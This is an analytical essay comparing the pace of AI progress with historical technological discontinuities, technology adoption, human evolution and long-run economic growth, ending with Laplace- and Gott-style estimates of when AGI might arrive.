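AI Impacts classes a jump of more than ten years as moderate and one of more than a hundred as large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it. If two data points in a row are far above the old trend, the researchers usually treat the faster pace as a new trend from the third point on. When a technology speeds up and stays fast, they therefore count a jump only at the start.

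Grace reports that ten events in 37 trends were both large and robust, though the same article's summary counts 38 trends. The sizes below come mainly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2021.

| Event | What jumped | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
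| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
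| A new class of superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. This share overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and it describes its figures as a loose upper bound. Even in this selected group, the average trend had a large, robust jump only about once every thousand years.

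### Nuclear weapons, a flight and a neural network

Engineers rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. On that scale, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons rated about 4,500, which is 11 more doublings. At the earlier rate of about one doubling every five centuries, that increase would have taken several thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and more than 3,000 years under other reasonable assumptions about the old trend.

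In 1945 the same weapons brought the largest jump on the list in explosive power per kilogram, but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, building one more early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. Including the cost of the whole wartime project raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These prices are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but nuclear explosives were evidently not thousands of times cheaper.

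Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the usual analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is about a nuclear pile that suddenly becomes reactive as its builders add fuel. That is unrelated to the jump in explosive power, which AI Impacts attributes to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so evidence of one doesn't support a prediction of the other. Explosive power also kept growing fast after the jump. By 1960, the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT by weight, having doubled in power about every 18 months since 1945.

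For about eighty years, ocean liners gradually cut the time it took to cross the Atlantic. Then, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at about 106 knots, four times the speed of the best liners. AI Impacts calculates that, at the earlier rate of progress, it would have taken another 351 years to reach that speed.

Airplanes themselves had made no such leap. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about the speed that liners would reach in 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of them. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster for 16 years before they had the range to cross, so all that progress entered the Atlantic record at once.

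Some of AI's apparent leaps, including much of this year's burst of solved mathematical problems, probably reflect steady progress that became visible only when it was enough for success. Anyone tracking the range of airplanes could have foreseen the distance record set by the first nonstop transatlantic flight in 1919. Similar forecasts are harder for AI because few tests record how close a failed attempt came to success.

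The first transatlantic telegraph shows how a narrow measure can mislead. It worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so the 2,085-year jump applies only to shorter ones.

AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell short of the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compared its results with those of the previous two ImageNet contests. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend when measured by error rate, four years by the logarithm of the error rate, which treats each halving of errors as equal progress, and six years by the inverse of the error rate. However, two years of earlier data can hardly establish a trend.

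Chess programs' ratings did not jump either. Between 1984 and 2018, their largest departure from the trend was equal to about four years of progress at the usual rate. An invention can be very important without causing a sudden change in any particular measure. Penicillin, which most people would call a breakthrough, caused no sudden drop in US deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

### Applying the test to AI

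If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, a new model with four times the horizon the trend predicts is two doublings, or 14 months, ahead of the trend. That is far less than ten years. The example is realistic, since the earlier trend would have given a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026 and the best public models reached up to 27 hours. They gained that lead gradually, over 20 months and many releases.

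If AI time horizons double every seven months, a model ten years ahead of the trend would be about 17 doublings ahead, a factor of about 145,000. If the previous model had a one-hour horizon, this one would have to complete tasks that take a person about 70 years of full-time work. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor would be about ten billion.

Slow technologies can therefore pass the test much more easily. Before 1945, an explosive less than 2% better than expected would have been ten years early. The transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the competition, which made it 351 years early. An AI model that led by the same multiple would be 14 months early. The main reason AI is unlikely to have a discontinuity is that it is improving at a record rate.

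AI Impacts' method suits its original purpose of finding out whether AI might reach human level much sooner than the trend in AI progress would suggest. It is less suited to measuring how disruptive a jump would be, because companies that have to replace their software and governments that have to regulate it care about how much more a new model can do and how many months they have to prepare.

One AI result does pass the ten-year mark. Of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, people resolved at most 0.9 a year before this year, so resolving 32 in six months amounts to about 35 years of progress. AI Impacts' thresholds class a jump of that size as moderate rather than large. The 32 resolutions are also not quite a single event, and much of the progress resembles the transatlantic flight.

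How often large jumps occur also depends on the type of measure. When AI Impacts sorted its trends into categories in a 2021 update, the 16 that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 32 large jumps between them, while the six that came closer to measuring overall performance had none. Engineers can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, as the Germans did with the Paris Gun, whose shells reached an altitude of 25 miles but were so inaccurate that they could barely hit a city. Broad AI indexes resemble measures of overall performance, so they should rarely jump. A narrow benchmark is more like a single feature, and a developer that trains specifically for it can produce a jump with little effect on anything else.

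AI is unusual in that its time horizons began growing faster without a jump of even two years' progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a discontinuity, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Nuclear weapons and superconductors, for example, both jumped ahead and then improved much faster. AI may again differ because its trend was already so steep. The one-time gain from reasoning models would have put a slower technology decades ahead.

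The result also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early against an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing hyperbolically, with a percentage growth rate that itself kept rising, on a curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such growth "continuous, but fast", following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to continue a trend that was already accelerating. Even a very abrupt change need not count as a jump if it follows such a curve.

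A hyperbolic trend can describe past growth well and still break down soon after the last data point, as the trend in ship size did. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

### Adoption of AI, computers and the internet

The figures above measure how much a technology improves, whereas Epoch AI's figure for mobile phones measures growth in adoption. The number of users doubled every year in the early 1980s, but the phones did not become twice as good every year. Claims about AI's speed often confuse adoption with improvement, especially when they cite how quickly ChatGPT gained users.

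Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared AI's spread with that of earlier technologies in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), using a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Nearly 40% of respondents had used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, within two years of ChatGPT's release. The researchers repeated the survey in August 2025, almost three years after the release, and compared the result with older surveys taken three years after the other technologies reached the mass market.

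| Technology | Start of the mass market | Share using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1981, with the IBM PC | 20% |
| Internet | 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic | 30% |
| Generative AI | 2022, with ChatGPT | 55% |

At work, though, people took up generative AI only about as fast as they had once taken up the PC, according to the first survey by Bick and his colleagues. The share of working hours in which Americans used it rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. At that rate, the share would double about every 19 months, which is quick for a workplace technology but much slower than the growth in AI's time horizon.

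Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that comparing AI adoption with that of PCs and the internet ignores the difference in cost and counts a person who asked one question as a user. A PC cost well over $1,000 in 1981, and early internet users needed a computer and a modem, while anyone who already owned a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Bick and his colleagues that the 40% adoption of 2024 amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The later survey gives a higher figure, but it does not remove the objection, since few people bought an early PC to use it once.

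### Is AI a "normal technology"?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become as important as electricity. By "normal" they mean that its effects will depend on people and institutions, and will probably take decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing better methods, building useful products, and the slower process in which people learn to use the products and organizations change to suit them. Rapid progress in the first stage can have almost no effect on the third. They expect the delay to be longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and customers will want evidence that a system is safe.

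Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. The first owners to electrify often replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once engineers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged factories around the flow of work. Workers and managers also had to learn a different way of running a factory.

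Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, gives an older example in *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024). Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in 1712. An observer who predicted then that engines would one day replace horses would have been right, but farmers were still using horses two hundred years later. Newcomen's engine burned so much fuel that it made sense mainly at coal mines. Engineers had to make engines more efficient, then smooth enough to drive textile machinery, then small enough to move a vehicle, and each improvement made only some of the remaining uses possible.

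This history is good evidence that early versions of a technology spread slowly when they are expensive and useful for only a few tasks. It is weaker evidence about AI, because many of the delays came from the steam engine's own limits. If steam engines had doubled in efficiency every few months, farmers probably would not have kept their horses for two centuries. The electric factory is a closer parallel, since the motors already worked but factories had to reorganize around them.

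The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply argues that AI is already spreading in fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution to slow it down. Doctors and lawyers can use a chatbot without waiting for a hospital or court to approve a system. Regulators can delay an official product, but they have much less control over what professionals ask a general-purpose model.

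The survey figures support the point about access, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still works in the same hospital, with the same appointments, records and liability rules. Factories also began electrifying with a change that was easy to make.

The larger disagreement is over whether AI has to spread before it transforms anything. In *AI 2027*, the decisive use of AI is inside one company, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Such a company doesn't need to persuade hospitals, schools or banks to change. It sets its own rules, its staff know the technology well, and it can restart a failed experiment without harming patients. If AI becomes much more capable this way, slow adoption elsewhere would temporarily reduce its wider effects without slowing the growth in capability.

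Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can advance so far ahead of use. In their view, developers learn much of what matters from real applications, and a company can't gain that experience faster than its customers allow. The argument is strongest for work whose quality takes months to judge, such as medical treatment or management, and weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once and AI has advanced furthest.

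The first evidence should come from AI companies, which have adopted the technology more heavily than almost anyone. In August, agents at OpenAI were already doing about three days of work for every day of human work. If the company's models now improve quickly at tasks on which they have had little feedback from its researchers or customers, the limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe is weaker than they think. If the gains remain mostly in code and mathematics, slow adoption in other industries will hold back AI's capability as well as its use.

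## AI compared with human evolution and long-run economic growth

People have worked on AI for about seventy years, or about 0.02% of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. That is about 0.6% of the 12,000 years since farming began and 1.4% of the roughly 5,000 years since people began to write.

A place near midnight on this clock shows only that a technology is modern, since most of the machines people use today are about as recent on this scale. Going from nothing to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 20 seconds sounds unprecedented, but powered flight is only 35 seconds old on the same clock, and the steam engine 90. The first container ship sailed in 1956, so container shipping is also about 20 seconds old.

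The clock also gives every year equal weight, although far more people are alive now than in the Stone Age. Demographers usually estimate that about 117 billion people have ever lived, about 9 billion of them born after 1956. Measured by births, AI's seventy years make up nearly 8% of human history. If progress depends on how many people are alive to have ideas, that share is more relevant than the 0.02% measured by years.

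AI's share of human history doesn't measure how fast anything improved. To compare rates of improvement, researchers need to measure the same quantity on both sides, which they have tried to do with the evolution of intelligence and with economic output.

### Brains and neural networks

Brain size is the easiest part of evolution to measure. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) estimates from fossil studies that the largest animal brain has doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common 550 million years ago. Brains in the human lineage grew faster, from about 450 cubic centimeters three million years ago to about 1,350 today. That is about 1.6 doublings, or one every 1.9 million years.

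Neural networks have grown almost a million times faster than brains did during human evolution. Rosenblatt's machine of the late 1950s had 512 adjustable weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. That is 28 doublings, one every 2.2 years on average. A weight is only loosely comparable to a connection between neurons, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. However, the number of transistors on a chip also doubles about every two years. Computers in general have outpaced the growth of brains since the 1960s, so this comparison doesn't set AI apart.

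Brain size is also a poor guide to ability. Human brains have grown little, if at all, in the past 300,000 years, yet people have gone from hunting with stone-tipped spears to building spacecraft. Most of that change came from culture, the ways people store, teach and combine what earlier generations learned.

Language models learn from thousands of years of accumulated human writing, while evolution had no such record to build on. Part of AI's speed therefore comes from absorbing what people had already worked out, so its pace and evolution's are not directly comparable.

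Paul Christiano has compared stages of ability instead of sizes, likening AI's progress to the steps from insect to lizard to primate. The oldest known insects are about 400 million years old, the oldest reptiles about 320 million and the oldest primates about 60 million. Evolution therefore took about 340 million years to get from insects to primates and only 60 million more to get to humans. If AI followed the same path at a constant multiple of evolution's pace, it would reach the level of an early primate only after 85% of the time from insect to human had passed.

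But AI has not followed that path. A computer beat the world chess champion 15 years before one could label photographs as well as an untrained person, even though animals could see hundreds of millions of years before anyone played chess. No animal is comparable to a system that can prove theorems but has never had to find food, so nobody can say which stage of evolution AI has reached.

Evolution is also a doubtful guide because natural selection favors whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and for most animals most of the time that was not higher intelligence. Christiano used this point in 2018 against a popular argument for sudden leaps in AI. That argument is that humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have similar brains, yet humans transformed the planet, so a small improvement to an AI system might have equally dramatic effects. Christiano replied that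 selection had hardly rewarded the ancestors of chimpanzees for inventing technology or building up a culture, so easy improvements in those skills could remain unused for a long time. AI developers continually look for useful skills, so he expected them to find such improvements one by one.

### The evolution anchor

The most careful attempt to express evolution and AI in the same units is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. Her "evolution anchor" estimates all the computing that nervous systems did between the first neurons and modern humans. She assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at a time and that an average one did about as much computing as a tiny worm, or 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second. Together they would have done 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, or roughly 10<sup>41</sup> operations over about a billion years.

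If researchers could find human-level intelligence only by repeating evolution's search, they would need about that much training compute. Cotra gave this hypothesis a weight of 10% and relied more on estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network as large as a brain.

The figure could be too high or too low. Most of those worms were not under much pressure to become cleverer, so a search aimed at intelligence should need far less computing. But evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Intelligent beings can only look back on a history that produced them, so they can't tell from their own existence how often evolution on other planets failed to produce intelligence.

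Recent AI results suggest that the anchor is much too high for at least some abilities. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2023. If the largest training runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year since then, they are below 10<sup>28</sup> operations, or less than a ten-trillionth of the anchor. Yet recent models have solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve. The anchor may be a better guide to skills that people never wrote down, which a model can't learn from text.

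An estimate of evolution's total computing measures how large the task was, so even a perfect estimate would not show whether AI is improving unusually fast.

### Hyperbolic growth

Economic output is a better basis for comparison because economists can roughly estimate it in the same inflation-adjusted dollars for ancient farmers and for companies that run data centers. If AI is as important as farming or industry, it should eventually change how fast world output grows.

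Over the past few thousand years, growth has itself sped up. A simple equation for this is

growth rate = *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup>

where *y* is the size of the population or economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *B* is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A doubling that takes 1,000 years is followed by others that take 500, 250 and 125, and infinitely many of them fit into 2,000 years. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and for any *B* above zero the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

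In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The exact day was a joke, because November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The curve predicted world population fairly well until about 1993. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and when the date arrived last month there were a little over 8 billion people.

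In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth accelerated because more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so better techniques mainly led to larger populations. Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22 from population figures covering a million years up to 1960, shortly before birth rates fell around the world.

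*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses a simple example to show why growth that depends on ideas tends to accelerate. An economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six and output ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich a society becomes.

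In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman fits the equation to world output instead of population. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He adds random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can affect all later output. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, and the median date at which output becomes infinite in the model is 2047, give or take 16 years. With other choices of data, the median falls between 2041 and 2060.

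Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, which would break the laws of physics. He sees the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than recent experience suggests and could shoot up or collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the same kind of model produced an explosion followed immediately by a crash.

The model also fits the past two centuries badly. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a certain date and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution looks like more than a random fluctuation around an old trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower than predicted. Without the random shocks, a curve with Roodman's *B* that reaches infinity in 2047 would have risen about 2.6-fold between 2000 and 2019, but world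 output only doubled.

If long-run economic growth is hyperbolic, an explosion in growth caused by AI would be a return to a very old pattern, and the steady growth of recent decades would be the exception.

### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, with rapid changes between them. His preferred model has three. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals. A new mode begins when a new way of producing things, which has been growing quickly on a small scale, becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

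| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode of economic growth was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculates that if another mode follows with a similar speedup, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Within six years of becoming noticeable, the new mode would multiply the economy by more than all the growth since two million BC.

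The forecast rests on very few cases. The table contains only two transitions, and although Hanson adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, brain size isn't economic output. The forecast also depends heavily on how he combines the modes. When he adds four exponential curves, the fit to the past is almost as good, but the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. His dates for the next transition range from 1963 to 2162.

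Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four curves predicted 35-fold growth in world output over the 20th century, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred model has since overestimated growth. In that model, farming and industry have equal weight in 2020, which implies that output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by then, but the latest doubling took 19 years.

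Roodman and Hanson therefore disagree about the pattern of past growth, but both of their models predicted faster growth in this century than the world has had. They also agree that past accelerations were very large. The move from farming to industry shortened the doubling time of output from centuries to decades. AI would be unprecedented by this standard only if it sped up the growth of the whole economy by even more.

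### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

These models can be no better than the estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend, and thought a single change around the time of the Industrial Revolution fit the evidence at least as well. When he fitted the growth equation to the population figures before 1700, the plausible values of *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero (no acceleration).

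AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy. It uses a series by the economist Brad DeLong, which Hanson also started from. DeLong derived most of the early figures in that series from population estimates that Kremer had used. Because these analyses share much of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

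Christiano, who discussed the post with Garfinkel, accepted most of his criticism of the data and showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for the year 1. The usual estimates imply that population grew between 40- and 75-fold over the 10,000 years before then. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, growth must have sped up, because the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase, far more than anyone believes. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, and the apparent acceleration nearly vanishes.

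Christiano still favored continuous acceleration because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and because a model with several separate modes has more numbers that a researcher can adjust to fit the past. Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways, including their energy sources, education and political institutions, that a one-time change between them is easy to believe.

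A more recent fit partly supports each of them. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. On these figures, the hyperbolic pattern covers about three centuries instead of twelve thousand years, and population left it decades ago.

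In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. He agreed that growth may speed up in episodes and thought they might well all be in the past. But he pointed out that such a history is hardly reassuring. If each new growth mode in Hanson's version arrives sooner than the last and doubles the economy faster, the economy is again heading for infinity.

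The dispute affects how surprising an AI-driven acceleration would be. If a reliable trend stretches back to the first farmers, a forecaster could treat renewed acceleration as normal. But one well-documented acceleration, or two if farming counts, is enough to show that such a change is possible and gives little basis for predicting when to expect another.

### Why growth might speed up again

The case for another acceleration depends more on the mechanism behind past growth than on the ancient data. In Kremer's account, extra output led to more people and so to more ideas. Extra output stopped leading to more people when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could provide another link between output and ideas. A richer world can build more computers, and if computers can do research, more computers would produce more ideas without anyone having to raise and educate another researcher.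 Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a new explosion, if the old pattern continues. Hanson noted in the 1990s that computer hardware had been improving for decades with a doubling time of one to two years, and that some observers expected computers to replace most human labor.

The same feedback may already operate inside AI companies, but it would face more obstacles across the whole economy. Factories, power plants and mines take time to build, and Roodman notes that even good ideas take time to spread. Each delay would slow the feedback, though growth could fall far short of infinite and still be much faster than today's.

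The strongest objection is that growth in rich countries has been steady. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, through the arrival of electrification, the car and the computer. If none of those technologies changed the trend, AI may not either.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation where Roodman did his research, answered in a 2021 essay that today's growth is itself abnormal. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for only about two centuries, much faster than in any earlier age. That growth can't continue for long either. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size in 8,200 years, less time than people have been farming. Our galaxy has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

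Karnofsky concludes that people living now are in an unusual period and should not treat its growth rate as natural. The argument is sound, but the limit it places on how long growth can continue is very distant. Growth could continue at 2% for another thousand years and then fade without ever speeding up. The calculation makes stagnation, collapse and explosion all easier to take seriously, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion this century.

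### AI's effect on output so far

AI has had little effect on economic growth so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the accompanying stock market boom is included. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare actual output with what it would have been if such investment had stayed on its earlier trend.

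Data center spending has had a small effect on US output because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centers and the machines in them has reached about 2.5% of US output, or $840 billion a year, more than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s at its height. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about one percentage point of that went to imports, which add nothing to domestic production. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing.

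Furman's earlier calculation, reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025), gave a very different impression, that US growth in early 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in data centers and information technology. The calculation only subtracts that investment from the total. It doesn't account for the imports that supplied the equipment, or for how the workers and money would otherwise have been used, so it can't show how much AI added to the economy.

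Construction spending is a poor test of whether AI resembles farming or industry. Both raised growth for centuries because they let people produce more with the same effort. Spending as much on useless towers would also raise output while construction lasted. Productivity is the better measure, but Furman left it out of his estimate. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

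In July, Furman estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019, according to 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (“Has AI really raised productivity?”), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period. Americans used generative AI in only 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, so a gain of half a percent overall would mean that they produced roughly 9% more in those hours. The two figures cover different dates, but they suggest that the total is small largely because use is limited.

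Other economists see an even smaller effect. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%.

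Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. That increase would make a large difference to living standards, since output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47. But it would make growth only 1.7 times faster, compared with more than a hundred times faster for the change from farming to industry in Hanson's model.

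The weak growth figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence that it won't. In 1750, almost forty years after Newcomen built his steam engine, world output was still doubling only about once a century. Output also doesn't measure some of what AI does. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to output, even if its ideas later turned out to be very valuable.

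If Hanson is right about how new growth modes begin, national statistics would show little early sign of one. A sector that makes up 0.5% of the economy and doubles every year adds half a percentage point to growth in the first year, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations, and about four points in the fourth. Hanson notes that the size of the rest of the economy almost always slows fast-growing sectors before they get that far. For the first year or two, output figures would look much the same whether the sector was about to slow down or start a new growth mode.

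## Forecasting from the age of the field

Every comparison so far depends on a choice of what to measure. A forecaster who distrusts all of them can still roughly estimate the chance of building AGI in the next ten years from the fact that people have tried for about seventy years without success. The estimate depends heavily on a few further assumptions.

2026 counts as another year of failure under Davidson's definition of AGI, which covers virtually every cognitive task. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but agents at OpenAI still fail at many tasks that take a person a few hours. Under a weaker definition, which requires only that a machine beat most people at most written tests, one could reasonably say that AGI already exists and there is nothing left to forecast. The calculations below count each year as either a success or a failure,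 even though ability comes in degrees.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, applies equally to an event that has never happened.

Suppose each year of AI research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Before the first year, Laplace would treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each failure then makes the high values less plausible. If *p* were 50%, seventy failures in a row would be almost impossible, but if it were 1%, they would be about as likely as not. After *N* failures, the probability density of *p* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To find the chance that the next *k* years all fail too, we average (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> over that density:

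(*N* + 1) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*N* + *k*</sup> d*p* = (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *k* + 1)

The chance of success within *k* years is therefore *k*/(*N* + *k* + 1). After 70 failed years, the chance of AGI is 1/72 in the next year, 10/81 (about 12%) in the next 10 years, and 50% in the next 71 years.

The result depends slightly on the length of a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 10/21, or about 48%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first would have given a decade without an earthquake a 1/2 chance and the second only 1/11.

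Sevilla and Erdil remove the arbitrary choice by making the trials shorter and shorter. In the limit, if something has not happened in a period *T*, the chance that it happens in the next *t* is

*t*/(*T* + *t*)

For AGI this gives 10/80, or 12.5%. The correction is small because seventy years is already long compared with a one-year trial.

Even this version assumes one imaginary past success, known as a virtual success. Sevilla and Erdil also tried a more neutral starting point, which favors no particular unit of time. It gives the chance that an event does not happen for another *t* years as (1 + *t*/*T*)<sup>−*S*</sup>, where *S* is the number of times it has happened before. For AGI *S* is zero, so the formula implies that AGI will never arrive. They avoid this by adding a virtual success, as Laplace's rule does. With half a virtual success instead of one, the ten-year chance falls from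 12.5% to 6.5%, and we can't determine which is right from seventy years of failure.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different argument. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a 2000 paper by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts Gott's visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott assumed that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future is three times as long as its past, and at the end it is a third as long. He concluded that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

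Gott's rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + *Y*) that something will continue for at least *Y* times as long as it has already lasted. If the search for AGI has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*), so the chance that it ends sooner is *t*/(*T* + *t*), as before. Strictly, this is the chance that the search ends, whether because it succeeds or because people give up.

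Gott usually gives a 95% range, which assumes the present is not in the first or last 2.5% of the total duration. The future then lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a search that has lasted 70 years, that is between 1.8 and 2,730 more years, so AGI would arrive between 2028 and the 48th century. Few people would dispute a range that wide, but it is little help for planning.

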